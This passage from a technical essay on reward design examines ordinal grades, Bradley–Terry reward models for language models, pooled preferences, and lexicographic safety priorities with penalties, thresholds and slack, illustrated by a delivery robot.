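Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning worked with a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 histories and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the one that led to better performance 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also had the coefficients, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficients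 and to 1.83 when the plot was added. They also tended to finish sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times did not include producing the ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues ranked the histories by how long the agent avoided hunger, rather than asking a human expert, and used the same measure to decide which reward function performed better. The result therefore shows that the coefficient helps designers use an accurate ranking, but not that people can provide one. People who judge episodes one at a time tend to neglect duration, so a designer who asks a human expert should show the histories side by side and state how long each one lasts.

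## What happens when ranks and grades are added as rewards

Ranking many histories is slow, so designers often collect grades instead. Suppose customers grade every delivery from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the designer uses the grade as the reward. Policy X always earns a 3. Policy Y earns a 5 on 60% of deliveries and a 1 on the rest. Y averages 3.4, so its expected total is higher than X's over any fixed number of deliveries.

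But the customers never said that the step from 1 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 5. If we recode grades 1, 3 and 5 as 0, 4 and 5, the order stays the same, but X now averages 4 and Y averages 3.

*The psychometric house-of-mirrors* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2022) compares such grades to a ruler with unevenly spaced marks. To look for uneven spacing in real data, Carpentras and Quayle used a survey of more than 140,000 people to build two scales of trust in science, each from three questions. People who scored 4 on one scale averaged about 4 on the other, but people who scored 10 averaged about 7. Random error probably explains part of this, since people with an extreme score on one set of questions tend to score closer to the average on another.

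### When every coding agrees

Some comparisons hold however we space the grades. Let f(k) be the reward for grade k, with higher grades earning more. A delivery graded 4 earns f(1), plus the gap between grades 1 and 2, plus the next two gaps. A policy's expected reward is therefore f(1) plus the sum, over grades 2 to 5, of

[f(k) − f(k − 1)] × (probability of grade k or higher).

If we subtract policy B's expected reward from policy A's, f(1) cancels, leaving the sum of each gap multiplied by A's chance of reaching the grade above it minus B's chance. If A is at least as likely as B to reach every grade, and more likely to reach at least one, no term is negative and at least one is positive. So a policy that stochastically dominates another has a higher average reward under every increasing coding.

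If neither policy dominates and their distributions differ, each is more likely to reach some grade. We can make either policy win by making the gap just below its favourable grade very large and the other gaps very small. X and Y are such a pair:

| Chance of reaching | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Y wins exactly when 0.6 × [f(5) − f(3)] is greater than 0.4 × [f(3) − f(1)], that is, when f(3) − f(1) is less than 1.5 times f(5) − f(3).

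### Can wellbeing scores be averaged?

Economists have had this argument about surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with life, usually from 0 to 10. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) traces the dispute. Andrew Oswald warned in 2008 that people might not use the scale evenly, though his own evidence suggested that they nearly did. In 2019, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that some way of renumbering the answers, without changing their order, could reverse virtually any finding from such data. Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2023 that a reversal is possible only when a factor such as unemployment has opposite effects in different parts of the scale.

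Their test estimates the factor's effect on the chance of answering at or below each grade. If all these effects have the same sign, no coding that gives higher grades higher numbers can reverse the result. When the factor only divides people into two groups, the effects are differences like those between the rows of the table, and the same-sign condition is stochastic dominance.

When a reversal is possible, its importance depends on how uneven the coding must be to produce it. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, which gives 0 for equal gaps and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place the eleven possible answers on a line, spaced to match how they had understood the scale. After checks and corrections, the average unevenness was 0.17. About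 36% of those who passed the checks said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few people exceeded 0.5. The average spacing across people may be more even, because one person's large gap at the bottom can offset another's at the top.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. For about 60% of them, some increasing coding reversed the sign, but this fell to about 25% if unevenness stayed at or below the average levels they had found, roughly 0.15 to 0.20. Most of the estimates were for background variables. Of the statistically significant estimates (at the 5% level) that the papers' conclusions depended on, almost none could be reversed within that range. These figures are worst cases, because the method searches for the most damaging coding, whether or not anyone uses the scale that way.

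The choice between X and Y is easier to reverse. The two policies tie when the gaps between the five grades are 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, an unevenness of only 0.12. Widening the lower gaps any further puts X ahead.

The estimated size of an effect is also much less secure than its sign. In American survey data with a median income of $54,000, equal spacing implies that it would take about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With an unevenness of up to 0.2, the figure could be between $186,000 and $312,000. The evidence therefore supports averaging for judging whether a strong effect is good or bad. But a robot that adds rewards must also weigh effects against each other, and the results depend heavily on the spacing.

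### Distances read from choices

Comparisons seem to avoid the problem, because nobody has to choose numbers. Developers of language models show people two answers to the same *prompt*, or request, and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the partial-return model applied to segments of behaviour. If people choose A over B with probability p, the gap between the scores is

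r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The gap between two answers comes from how often people choose each one. If they choose A 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and if they choose it 88% of the time, the gap is 2.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the formula by assuming that each answer has a fixed worth to a person, but that the person perceives this worth with a random error that follows a Gumbel distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of a model that allows other error distributions.

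The reward gap implied by a preference depends on how errors are assumed to be distributed. Under Bradley–Terry, a 99% preference implies a gap 4.6 times as large as a 73% preference does. With normally distributed errors, it is only 3.8 times as large. It is hard to tell from people's choices which model fits better. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, and the normal model predicts 89%. We would need thousands of comparisons to detect the difference.

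We can be more confident that two gaps are equal. If the errors have the same distribution in every comparison, and A beats B as often as B beats C, then the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, whatever that distribution is. A chain of answers in which each beats the next at the same rate could therefore serve as a standard sequence, like the manager's series of delays.

The assumption that errors are the same in every comparison is harder to defend. Almost every customer would choose a parcel that came five minutes earlier if nothing else differed. The same customers might split 60 to 40 between a fast routine and a gentle one, and feel strongly about the choice. Bradley–Terry assigns a reward gap of only 0.4 to the two routines and a much larger one to the five minutes. Choice frequencies measure how reliably people choose one option over another, which isn't the same as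 how much they care.

The zero point is also arbitrary for each prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose customers compare ways of handling a rainy round only with each other, and do the same for a dry round. If the rainy options score 1 and 2 and the dry ones 4 and 5, we can't conclude that the worst dry round was better than the best rainy one, because adding 10 to both rainy scores wouldn't change the predicted choices.

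These constants don't matter if the weather determines which rounds the robot makes, since every policy gains the same amount. But if the robot can refuse to work in the rain, the constants determine whether it should. Adding scores across prompts also requires a common unit. The Bradley–Terry model provides one by assuming that errors are equally large for every prompt. If errors are twice as large for rainy rounds, differences between those rounds look half as large as they are.

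*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes the related argument that relative scores give no threshold for calling an answer good enough. Its method instead estimates the probability that an answer deserves each of several ordered ratings. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that its rating is higher, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The method can also use labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality. But averaging the ratings to get a single reward would again assume that they are equally spaced.

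### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose three customers rank a fast, a gentle and a quiet routine from best to worst. The first ranks them fast, gentle, quiet; the second gentle, quiet, fast; and the third quiet, fast, gentle. Two of the three prefer fast to gentle, two prefer gentle to quiet, and two prefer quiet to fast. Each customer's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*.

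Dong and colleagues use an example with the same frequencies. To match a two-thirds majority, each routine must score ln 2, or about 0.69, above the one it beats. The three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero because we end at the routine where we started, but these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three routines the same score, so the reward model represents the customers as indifferent even though every one of them has preferences.

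Pooling customers' choices can make the formula fail even when no cycle results. Suppose half the customers see a gap of 4 between fast and gentle and none between gentle and quiet, while the other half see no gap between fast and gentle and a gap of 4 between gentle and quiet. In the pooled choices, fast beats gentle 74% of the time, and gentle beats quiet 74% of the time. From these figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that fast beats quiet 89% of the time, but the actual rate is 98%.

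Pooled scores can also contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of customers rank the routines fast, gentle, quiet and 40% rank them gentle, quiet, fast. Fast beats each of the others 60% of the time. Gentle beats fast 40% of the time and quiet every time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. If customers compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank options by this average, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. Gentle therefore gets the highest score even though most customers rank fast first, and fast would get the highest score if the quiet routine were removed.

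A reward model turns each answer into a list of features and scores that list, so two answers with the same features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues separate the resulting error into two parts: the information lost when answers that people distinguish have the same features, and the inconsistency that remains among answers with different features. A richer set of features reduces the lost information but exposes more cycles in people's preferences.

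Extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, because the scoring rule can ignore them. The paper concludes that richer features can make the fit worse, but in its own example with three answers, the best scores are all equal and the total error is the same with one feature or two. Only the division between the two kinds of error changes. In the paper's tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If each set of features just adds detail to the one before, that minimum must come from how the scores were fitted or restricted.

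Fitting a separate reward for each customer would avoid these problems. But to add those rewards together, somebody would have to decide how much a unit of one customer's reward is worth compared with a unit of another's, and the customers' choices alone don't determine that.

### Learning the spacing from graded comparisons

Developers who ask people how much better the preferred answer is have to turn grades such as "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" into numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe how others have chosen these numbers by hand. The developers of the language model Llama 2 tried requiring larger score gaps for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades. Another group treated four grades as probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, which correspond to Bradley–Terry gaps of about 2.9, 1.7,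 1.1 and 0.6.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. If s is the difference between two answers' scores and t is the upper boundary of grade k, the chance that a person gives grade k or lower is 1/(1 + e^−(t − s)). For example, if the learned boundaries put the start of "slightly better" at 0.5, "better" at 1 and "significantly better" at 4, then "better" covers a range six times as wide as "slightly better".

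The method replaces the assumption of equal spacing with two others: errors follow the same logistic curve in every comparison, and everyone uses the same boundaries for every prompt. It uses only the order of the grades, so a consistent shift in how people use them should do little harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 81% and 85%, even when they shifted every label, compared with 84% before.

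The best version beat all three hand-set methods in 7 of 12 comparisons across three language models, two training sets and two benchmarks. It predicted a person's exact grade on 30% of test examples and came within one grade on 73%. The best hand-set methods, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached 16% and 49%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the new method made 282 ranking mistakes, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, and that the average score gap in those mistakes fell by 87%. The lower count is good evidence of better ranking, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret. The training includes a penalty that keeps the boundaries small, and smaller boundaries tend to go with smaller scores. Dividing every score by ten would shrink the gaps by 90% without correcting any mistakes.

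### Splitting and merging scores

Developers often have another language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but these grades are noisy. For each of 1,000 prompts, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (*ODRPO*, 2026) had a model score eight answers 16 times each. The median agreement among the repeated scores was 0.61, where 1 means that they rank the answers identically.

The method splits a grade into yes-or-no questions. A 7 becomes "yes" to "is it at least 1?", "at least 2?" and so on up to 7, and "no" to the rest. Counting the yeses would give 7 again, but before adding, the method adjusts the result of each question separately. It subtracts the average for a group of responses to the same prompt and, in one version, divides by the standard deviation. With that division, the difference between passing and failing is 2 for a threshold that half the responses reach and about 3 for one that only one in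 eight reaches.

The spacing therefore depends on how hard each grade is for the current policy to reach, and it changes during training. Patel and colleagues add further weights that favour higher grades and thresholds that about half the answers reach. Neither the spacing nor these weights measure how much anyone values a better grade.

They say the method discards the assumption of a linear reward scale, but the objective they derive still depends on the gaps between grades. Without the extra weights, each gap is multiplied by (2/π) arcsin √P, where P is the chance of reaching the higher grade. With equal gaps, Y beats X by 2.26 to 2. Recoding grades 1, 3 and 5 as 0, 4 and 5 makes X win by 4 to 2.82. The formula still respects stochastic dominance, because every term rises with P.

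Training with the weighted versions raised the average score on three benchmarks by 1.2% to 3.3% compared with the standard methods. The biggest gain on a single benchmark was 14.8%, but one model became slightly worse at following instructions. The gains may come mostly from limiting the damage done by noisy grades.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when the question asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

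Viswanathan and colleagues score each answer several times with small parts of the reward model randomly switched off, to estimate the score's uncertainty. They then group answers whose scores are probably close, and number the groups in order. This assumes that answers fall into a limited number of quality levels, and that the differences between levels are larger than the reward model's errors. Numbering the groups 1, 2, 3 also makes the spacing equal again. A good answer scores two points higher than a bad one if the batch contains a middling group, but only one point higher if it doesn't.

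For one reward model, grouping raised the share of equally good pairs it treated as ties from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs it ranked correctly from 97% to 83%. When Viswanathan and colleagues used four reward models to train a language model, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and they report no significant losses. But each result came from only three runs. In one case, average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52% to 33%, which didn't count as significant because one failed run made the results vary so widely.

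### Using only the order

Other methods don't need distances between grades. Matthew Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975) starts from a ranking of whole sequences of outcomes, so it needs no reward for each step. It requires that a better continuation always make a better sequence, rather than that grades be equally spaced. Someone still has to supply the ranking of sequences, and an order on single grades isn't enough to produce it.

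Paul Weng's 2011 work on ordinal rewards starts from an order on individual grades and compares a policy's grades with a reference point. If the reference is a fixed mix of grades, we can give each grade a number equal to its chance of beating a grade drawn from that mix. The choice of reference then determines how far apart these numbers are. If most of the reference grades are 3s, a grade just above 3 gets a much higher number than a grade just below it.

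*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) compares each action with the other available actions. For each action, the program estimates how often each grade will follow, with later grades counting for less. It then calculates the chance that a grade drawn from this action beats one drawn from another action, counting a tie as half a win, and averages over the other actions. Y beats X in 60% of draws, whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as better grades get higher numbers. On several simple control tasks, the method performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

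This rule assumes that only the chance of winning matters, not that grades are equally spaced, so a 5 beats a 4 by as much as it beats a 1. The program also converts counts of grades into proportions, so ten deliveries graded 5 count the same as one.

The comparisons can form cycles too. Suppose action A always earns a 3, B earns a 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 2, and C earns a 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a 1. A beats B in 60% of draws, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 60%. Each action's average win rate against the other two is 0.50 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.48 for C, so the program chooses B. If C becomes unavailable, the program chooses A instead, although the rewards from A and B have not changed.

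Zap and colleagues motivate their approach with a medical example in which no number of cured patients should make up for one death. But their rule doesn't guarantee this. If one treatment cures 99% of patients and kills 1%, and another leaves everyone ill but stable, the first gives the better outcome in 99% of draws. Zap and colleagues suggest that a designer could have the program avoid the worst grade completely, which requires a separate rule.

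## Priorities that no exchange rate can express

Suppose the depot's manager always prefers the plan for a round that gives the robot the lower chance of injuring someone. She compares the expected number of on-time deliveries only if those chances are exactly equal. She then prefers a plan with no chance of injury and one expected on-time delivery to a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of injury and a thousand expected on-time deliveries.

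Such a ranking gives safety *lexical priority* over deliveries. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as an example. Asimov's robots must obey orders unless obeying would harm a human being.

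### Why one number is not enough

We can write each plan as a pair (s, d), where s is the probability that nobody gets hurt and d is the expected number of deliveries. If s and d can each take any real value in some range, no function can assign each pair a single real number so that the numbers preserve the manager's order.

To see why, suppose there were such a function. At each safety level s, one delivery is better than none, so f(s, 1) is greater than f(s, 0), and some fraction lies between them. Pick one such fraction for every s. If t is a higher safety level than s, even (t, 0) beats (s, 1), so the fraction for t is larger than the fraction for s, and every safety level has a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that we can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, and that we can't do this with the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore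 more safety levels than fractions, so no such function exists.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a square has as many points as a line, so we can match pairs of numbers one to one with single numbers, but no such matching preserves the lexicographic order.

The proof needs a continuous range of safety levels. If there is no randomness, each history has a whole number of injuries, k, and deliveries, n, and the formula −k + n/(n + 1) represents the manager's ranking. The term n/(n + 1) is always less than 1, so no number of deliveries can make up for an injury.

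But the expected value of this formula doesn't represent her ranking of gambles. The first parcel adds 0.5 and a 0.001 chance of injury subtracts only about 0.001, so a robot that maximized the expected value would take the risk. No other utilities would represent her ranking either, because her preferences violate continuity. That axiom requires a late parcel to be as good as some gamble between an on-time parcel and an injury. No such gamble exists, because she prefers the late parcel to any gamble with a chance of injury, and a gamble with no chance of injury is just an on-time parcel, which she prefers to the late one.

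### Utilities in order of priority

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence), each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of one. The manager prefers the lottery with the higher expected first utility, uses the second to break ties, the third to break any that remain, and so on. Anyone who satisfies those three axioms but not continuity therefore has lexical priorities of some kind.

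Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem with a finite list of utilities, which is right when there are finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite. For example, a manager might think two injuries infinitely worse than one, three infinitely worse than two, and so on. She would then need a separate utility for each number of injuries.

We can change the unit and zero of each utility, just as we can when there is only one. We can also add any multiple of a higher-priority utility to a lower-priority one. For example, adding five times the safety utility to the delivery utility changes no preference. The manager consults the delivery utility only when two plans are equally safe, and then both gain the same amount. So comparing two plans' delivery utilities is meaningful only if the plans are equally safe.

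Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many utilities a manager needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are enough. Their *Safety First* axiom requires that any lottery with some chance of a terrible outcome, here an injury, be worse than every lottery with none, however small that chance is. They keep continuity only for the safe lotteries and the other three axioms for all lotteries.

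The manager therefore compares safety first. Suppose plan A is safe with probability 0.9 and plan B with probability 0.8. Both have at least a 10% chance of injury, and independence lets us cancel that shared 10%. The rest of A is completely safe, while the rest of B still carries some risk of injury, so A is better. If two plans are equally safe, the whole chance of injury cancels and she compares what happens when there is no injury.

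A safe history with value v then has utility (0, v), and an injury has utility (−1, 0). A plan that is safe with probability s, and has expected value v when safe, has expected utility (s − 1, sv).

To apply this to sequences, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, in a version that also allows events after which nothing matters. Suppose the rest of a round has the utility (s − 1, w). Putting a safe event with reward r and multiplier γ in front of it gives

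(s − 1, sr + γw).

For example, the robot delivers one parcel on time, for a reward of 1, and then faces a street with a 10% chance of injury and a 90% chance of another on-time parcel. The street alone has the utility (−0.1, 0.9). With γ = 1, the whole round has the utility (−0.1, 0.9 + 0.9), or (−0.1, 1.8). The danger ahead reduces the value of the parcel already delivered from 1 to 0.9, because an injury cancels the value of everything else in the round.

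Under Safety First, an injury is worse than every outcome that isn't equally bad. Nothing can be worse than an injury, so one injury and ten must rank equally, and a robot that had hurt one person would have no reason to avoid hurting another. The more general form of their theorem avoids this by allowing a list of rewards for each event. We can give each injury a first reward of −1 and let the round continue, so that the manager compares the expected number of injuries before she compares deliveries.

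### A fixed policy is still enough

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor below 1, always has a policy that picks one fixed action in each state and is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this remains true for lexically ordered rewards. Problems that limit the expected value of a second reward don't always have such a policy. When the manager allowed misses on at most 10% of trips, her best policy was to toss a coin. The best policy in such problems can also depend on where the robot starts. Constrained problems violate independence as well as continuity. Under independence, a coin toss between two plans can't be better than both, so the robot never needs one.

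The proof assumes that every utility's own multiplier is below 1, so the result as stated doesn't cover the two-part utility from Safety First, whose multiplier on safety is exactly 1. If the multiplier on rewards is below 1, we can fill the gap in two stages. First, we keep only the actions that minimize the chance of injury in each state. Any policy that uses only these actions is as safe as possible. Second, we choose among these policies. This is an ordinary discounted problem in which we multiply each reward by the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so it has a fixed best policy.

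### How large a penalty is large enough?

Designers usually avoid all this by subtracting a large penalty for each injury. Whether this works depends on how close two plans can be in risk. Suppose the values of any two plans' deliveries differ by at most 100, and their chances of injury are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. If the chances differ, a penalty of P gives the safer plan an advantage of at least 0.001P, while its deliveries are worth at most 100 less. Any penalty above 100,000 therefore reproduces the lexical order exactly.

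*Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), a paper on dividing goods among people, treats lexicographic values as additive values with large gaps. If there is only one of each good, values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are enough, because each good is worth more than all the lesser ones combined.

The gap in risk may have no lower limit, though. Imagine that the robot can travel at any speed v from 0 to 1. It makes 100v deliveries on average, with an injury probability of 0.001v². A robot that maximizes 100v − 0.001Pv² chooses a speed of 50,000/P, or full speed if that is lower:

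| Penalty | Speed | Expected deliveries | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 in 40,000,000 |

Every finite penalty leaves the robot moving, but lexical priority requires it to stand still.

Choosing between routes at random can also create tiny differences in risk. Suppose a robot delivers 100 parcels by a perfectly safe route, except that one time in a million it takes a road with a 0.001 chance of injury. The lexical manager would rather the robot stayed at the depot, because this plan's risk of injury is one in a billion rather than zero. A penalty of 100,000 per injury lowers the plan's score by only 0.0001, so the plan still scores far higher than staying at the depot.

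The penalty still picks the right plan here, which is to take the safe route every time. More generally, if the town has finitely many states and actions, and both rewards have the same discount factor below 1, some finite penalty makes the lexically best policy best. This is because the robot needs to consider only policies that don't randomize, and there are finitely many of those, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) gives an example in which no weights single out the lexically best policy, but the order of priorities in that example changes from state to state, so it isn't evidence against using a penalty when the order is fixed.

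A designer who knows the town can therefore often find a penalty that works. Without knowing how small the differences in risk will be, though, a designer can't tell whether a given penalty is large enough.

### Learning with a very large penalty

An infinite penalty would always be large enough, but it would make every plan with any chance of injury equally bad, so the program would rank a 1% risk no better than a 50% risk. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, quotes a survey by Wirth and colleagues that uses the example of cancer treatment, where avoiding a patient's death should take priority over everything else. They note that "an infinitely negative reward breaks classic reinforcement learning algorithms", so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite number.

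Large finite penalties cause trouble because injuries are rare. If a road has a 0.001 chance of injury per round, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 practice rounds contain no injury and the road looks perfectly safe. If the penalty is 100,000, a single injury in those rounds lowers the average return by 100. The standard deviation of the return is about 3,200, so the program needs about ten million rounds to estimate the average to within one parcel.

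Rescaling makes this worse. If a program compares eight attempts and one ends in an injury, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks a ten-parcel difference between two of the others to about 0.0003. Computers also store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding a reward of 3 to a total that large leaves it unchanged. Capping extreme rewards would make learning more stable, but it would also undo the priority.

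Keeping safety and deliveries as two separate signals solves the problems of scale, but not the shortage of data. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (2026) calculates how many noisy observations it takes to identify the lexically better of two options. The number grows as the inverse square of their gap on the first priority, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. Distinguishing injury chances of 0.001 and 0.002 with reasonable confidence takes about 12,000 rounds on each road, while distinguishing 0.001 and 0.0011 takes about 840,000.

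A robot could injure people while collecting such data, so *LexiSafe* (2026) trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded data, in phases that put safety ahead of performance. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, give an algorithm for ordered rewards with a proven limit on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Even with such guarantees, no amount of data can prove that two roads are exactly equally safe, so a program that required proof before considering deliveries would never consider them.

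### Giving up everything for a negligible risk

Even with perfect knowledge, exact ties are rare. Almost every choice of street, speed or hour slightly changes the chance of an injury, so deliveries would hardly ever affect what the robot does. If staying at the depot is safest, the robot stays there. This is the main objection to lexical priority. Wray and colleagues call a strict order too rigid because it forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals that permit no trade-off may be less common in practice.

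Skalse and colleagues saw something similar in one test. An agent had to cross a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and at each step it had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The safest program they compared was lexicographic and earned no reward. But two other lexicographic programs earned the most reward, and were about as safe as most of the rest. Putting safety first can therefore make an agent useless, but it does not always do so.

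In another test, a car had to get through a busy crossing. None of the programs learned to avoid collisions noticeably better than a car that acted at random, but the lexicographic ones still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A manager whose first priority was avoiding collisions might prefer a car that stayed parked when it couldn't learn to avoid them.

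### Thresholds

One reply to the objection is to stop counting safety improvements beyond some level. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. The designer sets a threshold for each priority except the last, and the program treats all values above its threshold as equal. The manager might treat any chance of injury below one in a million as zero.

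This rule lets the robot leave the depot and keeps the ranking of plans transitive. But a threshold on the chance of injury violates independence, just as the limit on missed deliveries did. It also does not work with the usual method of learning, which calculates the value of each situation without regard to earlier events. If the threshold applies to the whole round, the robot's remaining allowance depends on the risks it has already taken.

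Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate another failure with a small maze. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal, which gives the only reward for that priority, and its second is to avoid bad squares. With discounting, only a move straight into the goal has the full value. If the threshold is set at that value, every earlier move falls short, so the agent keeps trying to improve on the first priority and ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every move has the full value because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it never has a reason to go there.

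Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves performance on one priority until that priority's threshold is met, then works on the next while avoiding changes that would damage those already satisfied. On a maze of this kind, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When avoiding bad squares came first and speed second, 7 of 10 runs did. The older method failed completely on these problems, so this is progress, but someone who puts safety first would want far greater reliability.

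### Slack

A threshold sets how good a plan must be, as in "get there within 30 minutes". *Slack* sets how far a plan may fall short of the best available, as in "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route", so the designer doesn't have to know in advance what travel times are possible in the town.

Wray and colleagues tested slack on street maps of ten American cities, with a car that could drive itself only on main roads. When the driver was alert, the program's first priority was to minimize travel time, but it could add up to 10 seconds to use self-driving more. When the driver was tired, its first priority was to minimize the effort of driving. On a map of Boston, it chose a direct route for the alert driver and a longer, mostly automated one for the tired driver.

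Wray and colleagues' method keeps the total loss within a limit δ by allowing each decision to lose at most (1 − γ)δ. If every decision loses that much, the discounted losses add up to δ. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10 seconds, each decision can lose only a tenth of a second. The car then can't make a turn that adds one second, even if it would never make another. Tercan and Prabhu report that this slack is generally too tight to reflect what users want. Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax the bound in practice, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

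Skalse and colleagues prove a similar bound. If the program ignores differences of up to τ at each decision, it can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) on the first priority. With γ = 0.99, ignoring differences of 0.0001 in the chance of injury could raise the total by 0.01, which is 100 times the difference ignored at each decision.

They guarantee the exact lexical optimum only if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. Taken literally, this condition rules out ties, and without ties the lower priorities would never matter. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference. Either way, they acknowledge that a designer generally can't know this difference in advance.

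With a larger tolerance, the guarantee covers only the top two priorities. Suppose the robot's priorities are safety, then deliveries, then battery wear. A tolerance on safety may let it choose a slightly riskier route because that route delivers one more parcel, no matter how much more it wears down the battery.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) also works through the priorities in order with a small tolerance. Its first priority is to minimize the highest cost at any single moment on a route instead of the total cost, so the planner has to include the highest cost so far in the state.

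### Small differences that add up to a cycle

Tolerance seems harmless when we look at one comparison at a time. Consider three plans, and a manager who ignores any difference in risk of up to one injury per million rounds:

| Plan | Injuries per million rounds | Parcels per round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 30 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because the differences in risk are too small to count and she chooses by the number of parcels. But C causes two more injuries per million than A, which is enough to count, so she prefers A to C. Her preferences form a cycle, and no numbers or lists of numbers can represent them. If she paid a small fee for each swap to a plan she preferred, she could go from A to B to C and back to A, having paid three fees for the plan she started with.

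The psychologist Amos Tversky found choices like these in an experiment he published in 1969. He offered people gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24. Participants saw the chances as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Many participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, but the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Tversky called the rule behind such choices a *lexicographic semiorder*.

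The experiment shows that such choices can occur, but it doesn't show that they are common. Tversky picked the eight participants from a group of 18 students because their answers in an earlier session suggested this pattern. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test, only one of the eight violated transitivity clearly enough to rule out chance.

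Measuring slack from the best available plan prevents a cycle within any one set of options, but it makes the choice depend on which other plans are available. With a slack of one injury per million, the manager can accept A or B when all three plans are available, and she chooses B. If A is withdrawn, B becomes the safest plan, C comes within the slack, and she chooses C.

A threshold of 2.5 injuries per million avoids both problems. A and B are safe enough and C isn't, so she ranks B first, A second and C third. But like any threshold on risk, it violates independence. Every way of softening the strict order while keeping part of it gives up some kind of consistency. A finite penalty keeps her preferences consistent, but it sets an exchange rate between injuries and parcels.

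### Do people refuse every trade?

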